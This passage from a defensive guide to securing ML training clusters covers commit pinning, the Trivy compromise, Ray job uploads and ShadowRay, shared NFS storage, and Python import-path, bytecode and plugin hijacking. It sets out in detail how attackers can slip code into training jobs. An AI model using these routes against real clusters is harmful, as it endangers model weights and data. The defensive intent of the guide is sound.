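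This is a minor risk for a training cluster, because an attacker could more easily steal a token than exploit SHA-1. SHAttered was a collision attack, in which the attacker crafts both files. To use one against a pin, the attacker would have to get the harmless file into the repository, wait for someone to pin it, and then swap in the other, all without triggering the collision detection. Replacing a file that somebody else wrote is much harder, and nobody has publicly done it for SHA-1.

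### Code that a pinned commit lets in

Users who pinned `trivy-action` to a full commit hash could still be exposed to the Trivy attack. Those who had pinned a commit from before 9 April 2025 received a safe copy of the action, according to GitHub, but that copy fetched `setup-trivy` by tag and so could run the malicious version. Users who pinned later commits were protected because those commits also pinned `setup-trivy`. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) directs its advice about checking logs to people who used version tags, so someone with an old commit pin could have wrongly concluded they were safe.

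A training repository can have the same gap, because the pinned commit may contain a script that runs pip without a lockfile, updates a submodule with `--remote`, or downloads a model without naming a revision. A reviewer can at least search the commit for such commands, since its files will not change.

Forks create another gap. A fork is a copy of a repository under someone else's account, and anyone can fork a public repository on GitHub. GitHub stores a fork's commits together with the original's, so a stranger's commit can be available through the trusted repository's address. Security researchers call such a commit an imposter commit.

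The attackers built the malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, by editing Trivy's build instructions to request a particular commit of `actions/checkout`, a widely used component. That commit downloaded malicious source files. According to ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), the attackers impersonated Guillermo Rauch, a real developer, in the commit. The reference had the form that security guides recommend, a familiar repository name followed by a commit hash, so a reviewer who checked only the form would have accepted it.

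The cluster can catch this by using `git merge-base --is-ancestor` to test whether the pinned commit is part of a branch in the trusted repository. An ordinary clone also helps because it downloads only commits reachable from the repository's own branches and tags, so checking out a fork's commit fails. Fetching the commit directly by its hash, or downloading an archive of it, may still succeed.

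Even a commit from the right repository may contain code that only its author has read. A researcher can write code, push it to a personal branch and pin its hash ten minutes later. The pin guarantees that all 64 nodes run that code, but it doesn't show that the code should be run.

### Signatures and protected branches

Developers can sign commits and tags with a private key. A commit's hash covers all its files, so one signature covers them all. Before launching anything, the start script can run `git verify-commit` or `git tag -v` with a list of trusted keys from the signed image rather than from the repository.

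A signature check would have rejected the false `trivy-action` commits, which were unsigned. But GitHub itself signed the genuine commits, as it does when a user merges through its website. An attacker who takes over an account with permission to merge can get the same signature by merging there. A team that wants to know which person approved a commit needs its members to sign with keys they hold themselves.

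An attacker with push access could also misuse a signed tag by pointing the name `v2.1` at the genuine signed tag for `v1.0`, which may have a known vulnerability. The signature would still be valid. The signed data includes the tag's original name, so the script should compare that name with the one it requested.

Protected branches link commits to reviews because the git host refuses force-pushes and requires a second person's approval before a merge. Administrators can usually bypass these rules, as can any automated account with an exemption. Branch rules don't necessarily cover tags, which the Trivy attackers moved.

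Pinning the commit and protecting the branch work best together. The submission tool looks up the latest commit on the protected `main` branch and writes its full hash into the job specification, where the admission check can read it. A small program inside the signed image then fetches that commit, confirms that it belongs to the protected branch, and only then starts training. Researchers will still want to run unreviewed experiments from their own branches, which the cluster can allow for jobs without access to valuable weights or private data.

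### Scripts piped into a shell

Start scripts often install a tool with a line such as `curl "$URL" | bash`, which downloads a shell script and runs it. The script at that URL can change at any time, with no record of earlier versions. The server can also send different scripts to different nodes, and the job keeps no copy to inspect afterwards. The shell runs the first lines while the rest is still downloading, so a dropped connection can leave the installation incomplete.

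A checksum, here the script's SHA-256 hash, fixes the contents:

```
curl -fsSL -o install.sh "$URL" &&
echo "$EXPECTED  install.sh" | sha256sum --check &&
bash install.sh
```

As with package hashes, the script's expected hash has to come from the signed image or a pinned commit, not from the server that supplies the script. When the publisher updates the script, the job will fail until somebody reads the new version and records its hash. Teams that want to avoid these failures can keep a copy of the script in their repository.

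The checksum covers only the script's text, not what the script downloads. Many installers download and unpack the newest release of a tool, so an installer that passes its checksum can still install a different release from one run to the next. For about three hours on 19 March, the newest release of Trivy was the malicious 0.69.4, and an unchanged installer could have fetched it. People who requested Trivy's container image by digest were unaffected, according to GitHub.

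The installer should therefore request an exact version of the program it downloads and check the program's hash. Anything the program fetches when it first runs should be handled the same way. Reading the scripts may not reveal every download. A trial run with outbound traffic blocked usually finds the rest, because the installation stops at each file it cannot fetch.

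## Job launchers that upload code and run setup commands

The example job's start script fetches its own code. Many teams instead use a launcher, which is software that submits a training job and often uploads the user's code with it. The code then comes straight from a researcher's laptop, including edits not committed to Git.

Ray, a framework for spreading Python work over many machines, is worth examining in detail because a single Ray cluster can run for weeks and accept jobs from many people.

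### From a laptop to a Ray worker

Ray users can specify a job's code directory, packages and environment variables in a group of settings called a runtime environment. Kulkarni and Oakes (2022), in *Handling files and packages on your cluster with Ray runtime environments*, present them as a way to avoid slow image rebuilds. Researchers can edit their code and rerun the script without restarting the cluster. Amazon also supports runtime environments on SageMaker, and AWS's *Managing dependencies with runtime_env* recommends them for fast interactive work.

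Suppose a researcher submits the example job with `ray job submit --working-dir .`, where the dot means the current directory. Ray's *Environment Dependencies* and Ray's source code describe roughly these steps:

1. Ray's client software hashes the files in the directory and makes a package name from the result. If the cluster already has a package with that name, the client uploads nothing. Otherwise it zips the files and sends them to the Global Control Store, a database on the head node, which is the machine that coordinates the cluster.
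2. An agent program on each node downloads and unpacks the package, unless the node has a cached copy. Ray's worker processes start in the unpacked directory.
3. The agent runs pip and adds the requested packages on top of those in the image. The requirements file can be part of the upload. Ray's default pip options don't include `--require-hashes`, though a user can add it.
4. Ray sets the environment variables, which override any existing ones with the same names.
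5. Each worker runs a setup hook if the user supplied one. This is a Python function that prepares the process, for example by configuring its logs.
6. The job's own code runs.

By default, Ray leaves the `.git` directory out of the upload, so the workers' copy has no record of which commit it came from or what the researcher had changed since. Ray also follows symbolic links, so a link to a shared directory adds that directory's files to the package.

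Ray can install packages late in a run. A program can attach a different runtime environment to a single task, and Ray installs it when the program calls that task, so an evaluation task on day nine can bring in packages that the run had not used before.

One experimental setting replaces the program that starts the workers, and the replacement can be a shell script from the upload. Another, `image_uri`, runs a worker in a different container image. Ray starts that container itself, so a signature check on Kubernetes pods would not cover it.

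### The hash in a Ray package's name

A comment in Ray's source calls the package's address "content-addressable", which suggests a guarantee like that of an image digest. The guarantee is much weaker. Gemfury's *packaging.py*, a copy of the source from an older Ray release on a package-hosting site, computes the hash like this:

```
hash = K ⊕ M(f1) ⊕ M(f2) ⊕ ... ⊕ M(fn)
M(f) = first 8 bytes of MD5(path of f, contents of f)
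```

K is a fixed starting value, and f1 to fn are the files and folders. The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. MD5 is an old hash function that cryptographers consider broken.

The result is 64 bits long, compared with 256 for an image digest. Accidental matches are still unlikely, with about a 1 in 37 million chance that any two of a million different packages share a name. But XOR is a poor way to combine hashes when someone may try to cause a match, because anyone who can add filler files can make the combined hash equal a chosen value without a long search.

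An attacker who can write to the store doesn't need to do that, because in this release the nodes don't check the hash. The download function fetches a package by name, saves whatever bytes come back and unpacks them. Replacing the stored package would put the attacker's code on every node without a cached copy. If the attacker stored a package under the right name before the researcher submitted the job, the researcher's client would find the name already in the store and skip the upload. Administrators should check whether the release they run still works this way.

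Ray names a wheel by its file name alone because the file name already includes the version. If a researcher changes the code and rebuilds the wheel without changing the version, the new wheel gets the same name as the old one.

A job can also give the address of an archive on GitHub or in a storage bucket for each node to download. In the older source, the node names its cached copy after the address. GitHub's `HEAD.zip` address always returns the latest commit, so a node that downloaded it on Monday and still has it cached will reuse Monday's files on Wednesday, while a node that joins on Wednesday will download the latest ones. Ray recommends an address that contains a commit hash, because nodes can also get different code if someone pushes a commit while they are downloading.

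### Functions sent from a notebook

Some of the code that reaches a worker was never in a source file. Researchers often work in notebooks, documents made of code cells that they run one at a time. A researcher can define a function in a cell and use Ray to run it on the cluster. Ray converts the function to bytes with cloudpickle, an extended version of pickle.

If a function comes from an ordinary module, cloudpickle normally stores only its name, and the worker looks it up in its own copy of the module. The worker has no such module for a function defined in a notebook, so cloudpickle stores the function's bytecode (Python's compiled instructions) and the values the function uses.

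Review is difficult because the saved notebook may not match the code that the workers run. Suppose the researcher defines `filter_batch`, submits the job, then edits the cell and saves the notebook. The workers run the old version, but the notebook, which is the only readable source file, contains the new one. A reviewer who obtains the stored function has to work from bytecode, which has no comments. The bytecode also depends on the Python version, so Kinetic requires the laptop and the container to have the same minor version.

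The setup hook can arrive the same way. In Gemfury's *setup_hook.py*, the client stores the serialized function in the cluster and puts its key in an environment variable. Each worker fetches the function, unpickles it, which can itself run code, and then calls it. Ray keeps the function's name in the job's settings for administrators who want to see what a job does, but a name such as `configure_logging` may not match what the function actually does.

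Teams can avoid most of this by keeping functions in a module in their repository and using the notebook only to call them. This is somewhat less convenient for researchers, who have to move code out of the notebook before they know whether it works.

### SageMaker, SkyPilot, Flyte and Kinetic

Other launchers follow the same pattern. SageMaker's Python toolkit can pack a source directory into an archive and upload it to Amazon's S3 storage. Software in the training container then unpacks the archive and runs the code. SkyPilot, which runs jobs on many clouds, copies a working directory to the machines. The fast registration feature in Flyte, a workflow system, uploads only an archive of the source, so a user can change the code and keep the old image.

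Kinetic also sends the user's source code separately from the image. When it builds the image itself, it tags the image with a hash of the build inputs, such as the dependency file and the base image. Jobs with the same build inputs share an image, even if their source code differs.

| Launcher | What the user uploads | Where it is stored | Who can overwrite it | Digest of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
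| Ray, local directory | A zip of the directory | The Global Control Store | Anyone who can write to the store, including jobs | A 64-bit hash in the name, which nodes in the older release don't check |
| Ray, remote archive | Nothing at submission | A Git host or storage bucket | Anyone who can change what the address returns | Only a commit hash, if the address has one |
| SageMaker source archive | A compressed source directory | An S3 bucket | Any account that can write to the bucket | None by default; the job has the archive's address |
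| SkyPilot | A working directory | The machines' own disks | Users and jobs with access to the machines | None by default |
| Flyte, fast registration | A source archive | Object storage | Any account that can write to the storage | A hash in the archive's address |
| Kinetic | A serialized function and project source | Cloud storage | Any account that can write to the storage | The image tag's hash doesn't cover the source |

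Launchers often run setup commands too. SkyPilot lets users list shell commands that prepare each machine before the job starts, and Ray's tool for creating clusters runs a similar list as each node joins. A replacement node can therefore end up with different packages from the other nodes, just as it can when a start script runs pip.

### Thousands of jobs after one admission check

When someone creates a Ray cluster on Kubernetes, the admission check examines the cluster's pods and finds a signed image. Researchers then submit jobs through Ray's interface, usually on port 8265 of the head node. These jobs run in existing containers, so Kubernetes has no new pod to check. If ten researchers each submit twelve jobs a day, the cluster will run 3,600 jobs in 30 days under that first approval. Kubernetes also checks nodes that join later, but their image and specification are unchanged.

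Code can reach a job without an upload. Ray's guide to Kubernetes permissions, for example, tests access by submitting a job that runs `python -c` followed by a short program. The whole program is in the command, so there is no package to inspect and no file on the shared drive.

Administrators can make some of this visible again by using RayJob, a type of Kubernetes object that describes a Ray job and its runtime environment. They can then set a policy that rejects, for instance, any RayJob that lists a package without an exact version. This is only a partial fix because the program can change its runtime environment after it starts. Ray merges the program's runtime environment with the submitted one, and a single task can replace the job's package list with its own.

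### ShadowRay

For years, anyone who could reach Ray's job interface could run code through it without a password. In late 2023 this behaviour received the vulnerability number CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed that it was a vulnerability, arguing that Ray exists to run code and that it documents the need to keep clusters inside a strictly controlled network.

Many users had not done so. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported a series of attacks, which it named ShadowRay, on Ray clusters exposed to the internet. The attacks had begun by September 2023. The attackers stole credentials and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second wave, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others.

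Anyscale was partly right, because a job interface has to run users' programs to be useful. But its position left the network as the only defence, so one wrong firewall rule was enough to expose a cluster. A private network also doesn't protect against an employee's stolen laptop or a hostile job on the same cluster, because both are already inside the network.

Ray 2.52.0 added token authentication, which requires clients and nodes to present a shared secret before the cluster accepts their requests. The feature was off in that release unless an administrator set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`, and that default received its own vulnerability number, described in Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351*. According to Ray's newer documentation, authentication is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61.

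The token should keep out strangers on the internet, provided it stays secret. Ray sends it in plain text over HTTP, so the connection also needs encryption. Ray's *Token Authentication* also notes that Ray's developers must add the token check by hand to each new HTTP service, so a service they forgot would accept requests without a token.

The token gives less protection inside the cluster. It never expires, and because everyone uses the same one, no one can tell from a log of its use who submitted a job. Every node also needs a copy, so a malicious package that runs in one job can probably read the token and use it to submit other jobs.

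### Restricting the launcher, and the cost to researchers

Since version 2.55.0, Ray can use Kubernetes to control who has access to a cluster. An administrator gives each person permission to use a particular cluster, and that person submits jobs with their own credentials. After the administrator withdraws permission, access can last up to five more minutes because Ray caches access decisions. This requires little extra work from researchers (mostly fetching a token and setting an environment variable), so it is a sensible place to start.

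It doesn't make every submission traceable, though. Ray's containers hold their own Kubernetes token, with write access to the cluster, so that they can communicate with each other. If code inside a job used that token to make a submission, the submission would appear to come from the cluster. An authorized researcher can also still submit any code.

Write-once storage prevents people from replacing code after it's uploaded. The team's submission tool puts each archive in a bucket under a new name, and nobody has permission to overwrite it. With 20-megabyte archives and 200 jobs a day, 90 days of uploads take up 360 GB, which is less than one checkpoint of a large model. Researchers would hardly notice the change. Administrators need to be careful with the settings, though, because Amazon's Object Lock protects each stored version of a file but still allows a newer version under the same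 name. A job that specifies only the name will get the newer version. The job should specify the version too, or the bucket should reject uploads to existing names.

Pinning the archive by its SHA-256 hash also lets the job detect a replacement. A small program in the signed image can compare the archive's hash with one in the job specification. A URL with a full commit hash identifies the intended version, but GitHub's zip doesn't contain the Git data that a node would need to recompute the commit's hash, so the node has to trust GitHub to send the right files. The team should keep its own copy of the archive, because GitHub generates its zips on request and could change how it compresses them, which would change the SHA-256 hash.

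Researchers will notice this option more because they have to commit and push their code before every run, even to test a one-line change. A submission tool can commit and push the code to a personal branch automatically. Jobs also need credentials to fetch code from private repositories. Ray's documentation includes an example for development that puts a personal access token in the archive's URL, which exposes the token to anyone who can read the job's settings.

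The strictest option is to disable runtime installation and keep all code and packages in the image. The newer edition of Ray's *Environment dependencies* describes addresses such as `local:///app`, which make workers start in a directory that already exists on every node, so Ray uploads and downloads nothing for the working directory. Blocking access to package indexes stops most other installations. However, each edit then requires an image build, which runtime environments were meant to avoid.

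Even then, the job interface would accept a program in the command line or a function from a notebook. For jobs that handle valuable weights, it is safer to create a new cluster for each job, fix its command in the specification and close the interface to users. The admission check then runs once per job. The wait for a new node is 2 to 5 minutes, according to Kinetic. That hardly matters before a month-long run, but it would frustrate someone debugging a data loader. Debugging can stay on a long-lived cluster that has no credentials for the valuable weights.

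## Shared filesystems that jobs load code from

On many clusters, every machine can open the same files over the network, so a launcher doesn't need to copy code to the machines that run a job. The example job relies on this shared access when its start script adds a shared directory to Python's import path.

### What clusters keep on shared storage

NFS (Network File System) lets a machine use a directory on a server as if it were on a local disk. Lustre does much the same for larger clusters, spreading the files over many servers. NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD, a design for large GPU clusters, puts users' home directories on NFS. NVIDIA also tells users to keep their scripts, code and image-building instructions on shared storage.

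Teams usually add a checkout of their repository, a folder of launch scripts and some conda environments to the shared filesystem. A conda environment is a directory, created by the conda package manager, that can hold a complete Python installation. A job that activates one may use its Python interpreter instead of the image's.

Some organizations deliberately build shared storage for code. Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, with one storage system for training data and checkpoints and a separate NFS system, developed with the company Hammerspace, for engineers' work. Code changes on the NFS system are immediately available to every node, so engineers can interactively debug jobs that use thousands of GPUs. Conference slides from Meta (2025) still listed the system.

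Nebius' *Soperator cluster architecture* describes a cloud service that runs Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, inside Kubernetes pods. The pods have images, but a job's entire root directory is a shared filesystem, which Nebius says may contain a different Linux distribution from the image. A package installed on one node appears on all of them and survives restarts. A signature on the pod's image would therefore cover very little of what a job runs.

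A job can also load shared code by default. Version 1.9 of the software from Cerebras, which makes AI computers, tries to build a container with the user's Python packages. If the build fails, the software mounts the packages from the user's environment over NFS, unless the user has disabled this. The build needs access to PyPI, so a cluster that blocks outbound traffic to control which packages its jobs use would trigger the fallback.

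### Mounts that hide signed files

A mount attaches a directory from elsewhere to a path inside the container. If the image already has files at that path, the mount hides them for as long as the container runs. Docker's *Bind mounts* demonstrates this by mounting the host's `/tmp` over the container's `/usr`. The container then fails to start because its main program was in `/usr`.

A replacement directory that contains the files the job needs causes no such error. Suppose the signed image has a reviewed program at `/workspace/train/main.py`, and the job specification mounts `/shared/lm/train` over `/workspace/train`. The command `python /workspace/train/main.py` now runs the team's copy, `/shared/lm/train/main.py`. The signature is still valid because the image hasn't changed. Docker mentions mounting over existing files as a convenient way to test a new version of a program without building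 a new image.

An admission policy that receives the whole specification can reject mounts over directories where the image keeps code, such as `/usr`, `/opt` and `/workspace`. This protects only the image's own files. The job can still load code from a mount at a new path, as the example job does.

### Home directories at Aalborg University

Singularity, a container system common on university clusters, mounts the user's home directory into every container by default. Aalborg University's *Python pip in containers* warns users about a problem this causes.

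A Singularity image can't change once built, so when a user runs pip inside the container, pip puts the packages in `.local`, a hidden directory in the user's home, where they remain after the container stops. When the user later starts a container from a different image, Python may load the packages in `.local` instead of the image's own because of the order in which it searches for modules. If the versions are incompatible, the user's software fails to run.

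A user's forgotten install from one project changed which code ran in another, even though both images were intact and there was no attack. People notice these accidents when the program crashes, but a package that worked with the rest of the image would have replaced the original with no visible sign.

Aalborg University recommends building packages into the image. As a last resort, it suggests giving each image its own directory and mounting it over `.local`, which hides the original contents. This stops the images from interfering with each other, but the packages still come from outside the image, and any job with write access to the directory can change them.

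Other universities recommend a similar arrangement. KAUST's *Persistent pip Installs with Singularity on Ibex* tells users to install packages in a directory outside the image and add it to Python's search path. It lists keeping the container unchanged and reproducible as an advantage, but this is true only of the image, not of the run. The sample job script installs scikit-learn and pandas, without specifying versions, if scikit-learn can't be imported. Later jobs use whatever the first one installed. KAUST also recommends pinning versions and using a separate directory for each project, which would help make runs reproducible.

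### Who can write to the files

Linux identifies each user by a number called the uid and each group by a number called the gid. Each file has an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. Teams often create a shared group and let its members write to the team's directory, so every job that runs with that group can write there too.

Making a file read-only doesn't necessarily protect it, because deleting or replacing it requires write permission on its directory, not on the file. Somebody who can write to `/shared/lm` can likewise rename its `lib` subdirectory and put a new one in its place. Administrators therefore have to check who can write to each directory on the path to a module.

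An NFS server applies these permissions to the uid and gid in each request. According to *exports(5)*, the manual page for the Linux server's settings, the default security mode has no cryptographic protection. The server can restrict which machines connect, but it accepts the IDs they send, so anyone with full control of a permitted machine can claim to be any ordinary user. Lustre also accepts the client's IDs by default, though administrators can remap or restrict them.

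The root user (uid 0) is a partial exception. NFS servers normally treat requests from root as coming from an anonymous user with few permissions, a practice called root squashing. Red Hat's *Do Not Use the no_root_squash Option* warns that turning this off lets root on another machine change any shared file and leave malicious programs for others to run.

Root squashing doesn't cover other uids, though. A process that runs as root in a container can usually switch to uid 2001, and the server will then treat it as user 2001. An admission policy should therefore assign each job's uid and gids, not just forbid root.

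Wiz's *SAPwned* shows both weaknesses in SAP AI Core, a service on which SAP's customers train and run models. SAP's admission check refused to run containers as root but accepted every other uid. Wiz's researchers chose 1337, the uid of the network proxy that restricted their job's traffic, and so escaped the restrictions. On the internal network they found six file shares that required no credentials, and they could have edited the customers' code and training data stored there. SAP had fixed all the reported vulnerabilities by May 2024, and Wiz says nobody compromised customer data.

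The researchers opened the shares with ordinary NFS tools, so they didn't need a mount in their job specification. A policy on mounts is therefore not enough if jobs can contact the storage server directly. When the host attaches the storage, as it usually does on Kubernetes, the containers don't need direct access to the server, so administrators can block it.

Vertex AI, Google's managed training service, supports only unauthenticated NFS shares. Google Cloud's *Mount a Network File System share* states that a training job will fail if the share requires a username and password. The share must have a private network address, and Google tells customers to set permissions to protect their data. These measures keep out strangers on the internet but give much less protection against a hostile job on the private network, because the server applies the permissions to an identity it has not verified.

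Kerberos, an authentication system that issues users temporary tickets, provides that proof. NFS can also use Kerberos to encrypt requests and detect tampering with them. But tickets often expire within a day, so a month-long job needs a way to renew them. Anyone with root access to a node can usually use the tickets stored there. Kerberos also identifies the researcher rather than the job, so if one researcher runs both an untrusted experiment and the main training run, either job can write to everything that researcher can.

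Administrators can instead require each machine to present a certificate when it connects. This keeps unknown machines out, but the server still accepts whatever uid an approved machine sends.

### How a data-cleaning job reaches the model weights

Suppose the team from the example job keeps shared modules in `/shared/lm/lib`, where everyone in the team's group can write. A nightly job cleans text from the web. It has a key for a bucket of public data and no access to model weights, so the administrators consider it low-risk.

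1. On Monday night the cleaning job installs a malicious package. The package's code runs with the job's uid and the team's gid.
2. The code adds a few lines to `text_utils.py` in the shared directory. The file's existing functions still work, and the NFS server permits the change because the group has write access.
3. The job ends. The cluster deletes its container and revokes its credentials.
4. On Tuesday morning the training job starts from a signed image and passes the admission check.
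5. The training program imports `text_utils`. Python runs the added lines inside the training process, which has the model in memory and a key for the bucket that holds its weights.

The attacker doesn't need to exploit a bug. Blocking network traffic between the two jobs makes no difference, because they don't run at the same time.

The condition for this attack is simple. If W(A) is the set of files that job A can write and L(B) the set from which job B loads code, then A can run code in B whenever the sets overlap:

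W(A) ∩ L(B) ≠ ∅

The attack can also take several steps. Suppose the administrators switch the training job from `lib` to `/shared/tools`, which the cleaning job can't write to. If an evaluation job still imports from `lib` and can write to `/shared/tools`, the cleaning job can take over the evaluation job and use it to reach the training job. An administrator who only compares the cleaning job's permissions with the training job's imports will miss this.

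The attack also persists after the first job ends, since Docker and other container systems keep a shared volume's contents when they delete a container. Rebuilding and re-signing the image wouldn't remove the altered code either. If 40 jobs a day import the module and the team notices after 21 days, the code will have run in 840 jobs. PyPI found the malicious LiteLLM releases within hours with help from outsiders, but outsiders aren't scanning a private team directory.

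Any running job that has loaded the altered module can change the file back after the team restores it. The team should stop those jobs and block writes to the directory before it restores the file and replaces every credential the jobs held. It also has to check any other code those jobs could have changed.

### Files that change during a run

Even without an attacker, a long job can load a mixture of old and new code, because Python doesn't reread modules it has already imported. If a job imports one of two related modules on Monday and a colleague edits both on Wednesday, a later import of the second module will combine its new version with the old version of the first. A data loader that starts new worker processes for each pass over the data may load the new versions of both while the main process keeps the old ones.

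A replacement node that loads code from a shared filesystem causes the same mismatch as one that clones `main` again. Even nodes that start together can briefly read different versions of a file, because NFS clients cache file attributes for up to a minute by default.

Upgrading a conda environment while a job is using it can crash the job, because the system may still need to read parts of a compiled library after loading it. Editing a job's start script during training can also change the commands that run afterwards, because Bash, the usual Linux shell, reads a script gradually as it runs.

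The job's records may not show any of this. Valohai's *Google Cloud Filestore*, for example, warns that the platform doesn't version files on mounted NFS storage. A system like Meta's is meant to make changes available immediately for interactive debugging, but during a month-long run the team needs the files to stay the same.

### Separate identities for publishing and running code

The best fix is to prevent jobs from writing to any directory that more trusted jobs load code from. One identity publishes code, and the jobs run under other identities that can only read it. A publishing tool copies a commit from the protected branch to a new directory named after the commit's full hash. It never edits an existing directory, so a later release can't alter the files a running job is using.

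The storage server should enforce this, because a job could misstate its uid. A sample configuration in *exports(5)* lets every machine in an organization read `/usr` but allows only a trusted group of machines to write to it. A cluster can do the same for published code, with a dedicated publishing machine as the only writer. That machine needs strong protection, because whoever controls it can change the code for every job.

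Published code should also have its own filesystem. According to the manual page, if a server shares only a subdirectory, a malicious client may be able to reach files elsewhere on the same filesystem by guessing their internal identifiers. The client may also be able to open files in one subdirectory under another's security settings.

Researchers will find this slower than saving a file in the team directory. They can keep a writable directory for debugging, as long as jobs with valuable credentials never load code from it. Jobs also need somewhere to write results and checkpoints, and loading a checkpoint can run code.

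### Snapshots and per-job copies

A snapshot is a read-only view of a filesystem at one moment. If every node mounts the same one, replacement nodes and restarted jobs get the same files as the original nodes. Investigators can also compare snapshots to find out when a file changed. But if someone altered a module before the snapshot, the snapshot contains the altered version. A team that keeps snapshots for 14 days and discovers an attack 21 days after it happened will have no clean snapshot left.

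A job can instead copy its code to local disk before it starts. The submission tool should make one copy and distribute it, because nodes that each copy the live directory at different times may get different versions of the code. Sending 50 MB of source to 64 nodes transfers only 3.2 GB in total. A 10 GB conda environment would require 640 GB, so it is better to put the environment in the image. Like a snapshot, the copy is only as trustworthy as the directory it came from.

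### Jobs without home directories, and monitoring for changes

Sensitive jobs shouldn't mount anyone's home directory. Besides Python packages, a home directory can contain shell startup files and settings that cause programs to load extensions. Many programs write to the home directory, so the cluster can give each job an empty temporary one and supply any credentials separately. Singularity's `--no-home` option leaves the home directory unmounted unless the user starts the container from there, so the job should start somewhere else.

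Change monitoring is useful mainly on published code, where any write from an identity other than the publisher's should trigger an alert. In a team directory that people edit hundreds of times a day, an attacker's change would be hard to pick out. Linux's usual tool for watching files, inotify, doesn't report changes that other machines make over NFS, so monitoring has to run on the storage server or regularly compare file hashes. Modification times are a poor substitute for hashes because a file's owner can set them to any value.

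If the monitor compares hashes every ten minutes, a job that starts between checks can import an altered file before anyone gets an alert. The monitor should therefore keep a list of the jobs that have mounted the directory, so the team knows which ones to stop.

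## How Python decides which files to run

The example job's start script adds `/shared/lm/lib` to Python's import path and then runs `python main.py`. Python usually runs code from several other files before it reaches the first line of `main.py`, and most import statements make it search a list of directories. An attacker can therefore run code in the job without changing `main.py`, by putting a file with the right name in the right directory.

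### What runs before the program

On Linux, `python main.py` goes through roughly these steps:

1. The dynamic linker, a small program that loads compiled libraries, loads the ones Python needs. It first reads two environment variables. `LD_PRELOAD` lists extra libraries to load ahead of the others, and `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` lists directories to search before the system's own. A preloaded library can run code before Python does.
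2. Python reads environment variables whose names begin with `PYTHON`. `PYTHONPATH` adds directories to the import path, and `PYTHONHOME` gives the location of the standard library, the modules that come with Python.
3. Python loads a standard module called `site`, which adds the `site-packages` directories, where pip installs packages. The user's own directory, inside `.local`, comes before the system's.
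4. `site` reads the files ending in `.pth` in each `site-packages` directory. Most lines in these files name a directory to add to the import path, but Python executes any line that starts with `import`.
5. `site` tries to import a module named `sitecustomize`, which an administrator can write to configure Python, and then `usercustomize`, its equivalent for a single user. According to Debian's *site.rst*, a copy of the Python 3.14 documentation, Python silently carries on if there is no `sitecustomize`.
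6. Python puts the program's directory at the front of the import path and runs the program.

Python reads `.pth` files only in `site-packages`, so one in `/shared/lm/lib` has no effect if the start script added that directory through `PYTHONPATH`. But Python finds `sitecustomize` through the ordinary import search, which checks `PYTHONPATH` first. If anyone in the team's group saves a `sitecustomize.py` in the shared directory, every later Python process with that `PYTHONPATH`, including pip, will run it. Python imports only the first `sitecustomize` it finds, so it will skip any that the administrator installed in `site-packages`.

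Teams have good reasons to set the linker variables. Some preload a faster memory allocator, and many images use `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` to find GPU libraries. An admission policy can reject values in the job specification that point outside the image, but a start script can still set the variables after admission.

### A stray `einops.py`

When a program imports a module, Python first checks whether it has already loaded it, then whether the module is built into the interpreter. If neither is true, Python searches the import path in order and stops at the first match.

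Suppose `/shared/lm/run7/main.py` imports `einops`, a small library in the signed image for rearranging arrays. A colleague who has been trying out the library has saved her notes as `einops.py` in the same directory.

| Order | Kind of directory | Path | Match for `einops` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program's directory | `/shared/lm/run7` | The colleague's `einops.py` |
| 2 | `PYTHONPATH` | `/shared/lm/lib` | None |
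| 3 | Standard library | `/usr/local/lib/python3.14` | None |
| 4 | User packages | `/home/ana/.local/lib/python3.14/site-packages` | None |
| 5 | System packages | `/usr/local/lib/python3.14/site-packages` | The library from the image |

Python loads the colleague's file and never reaches the fifth row. If her notes lack a function the program needs, the job crashes and somebody finds the file. An attacker's version could supply every needed function, and the job would then run normally. `pip show einops` still shows the version in the image because pip reads the installed package's records. A hash of the image's `site-packages` also still matches. Printing `einops.__file__` from inside the program normally reveals the path, but hostile code can change that value.

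The directory in the first row depends on how the job starts. It is the directory that contains the program when the command is `python main.py`, and the shell's current directory when the command is `python -m train`. Files in the first two rows can also replace standard modules, because Python searches those rows before the standard library. A file named `random.py` in `/shared/lm/lib` would replace Python's random number module in every job that uses the directory.

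When two modules in a directory have the same name, Python loads a package folder rather than a single file, and a compiled library rather than a source file. A reviewer may therefore read `text_utils.py` while Python ignores it and loads a compiled `text_utils` library from the same directory.

### Bytecode files

Python compiles each imported module to bytecode and normally saves the result in a `__pycache__` folder beside the source. Later runs load the saved file, which ends in `.pyc`, if it passes a validity check. The check has three modes:

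- In timestamp mode, the default, the `.pyc` file records the source's modification time and size. Python compares them with the current source file.
- In checked-hash mode, the `.pyc` file records a 64-bit hash of the source, which Python recomputes.
- In unchecked-hash mode, Python loads the `.pyc` file without looking at the source.

All three modes handle outdated bytecode, but none verifies that the bytecode came from the source. Anyone who can write to `__pycache__` can store different bytecode with the correct time, size or hash in its header. The source file doesn't change, so a reviewer who reads it or a monitor that hashes only `.py` files will miss the change.

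The default mode can also fail by accident. Suppose a submission tool unpacks each upload over the last one and gives every file the same timestamp so that identical code produces identical archives. If a researcher changes the learning rate from `3e-4` to `1e-4`, the file's size and timestamp stay the same, so Python runs the old bytecode with the old learning rate.

Starting Python with `-X pycache_prefix=` set to an empty, private directory solves both problems, because Python then ignores the `__pycache__` folders. The job has to compile its modules again, which slows the first imports. The `-B` switch only stops Python from writing bytecode, not from reading it. Python will also import a `.pyc` file placed directly in a module directory if there is no source file of the same name beside it.

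### Plugins that packages register

An installed package can register itself as a plugin for another program through an entry point, a line of metadata that names a module or function. The other program looks up all the entry points in a group and imports what they name. Python itself does nothing with entry points at startup.

Since version 2.5, `import torch` has by default loaded every installed package registered in the group `torch.backends`, so that makers of AI chips can add support for their hardware. A malicious package could register there and run in almost any training job, without a startup hook and without the team's code importing it. Setting `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD=0` turns the feature off, and hardware that PyTorch supports directly doesn't need it.

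Python's lookup covers the whole import path, not just `site-packages`. A metadata folder in `/shared/lm/lib` can therefore register a plugin that pip never installed.

### The LiteLLM compromise of 21 October 2026

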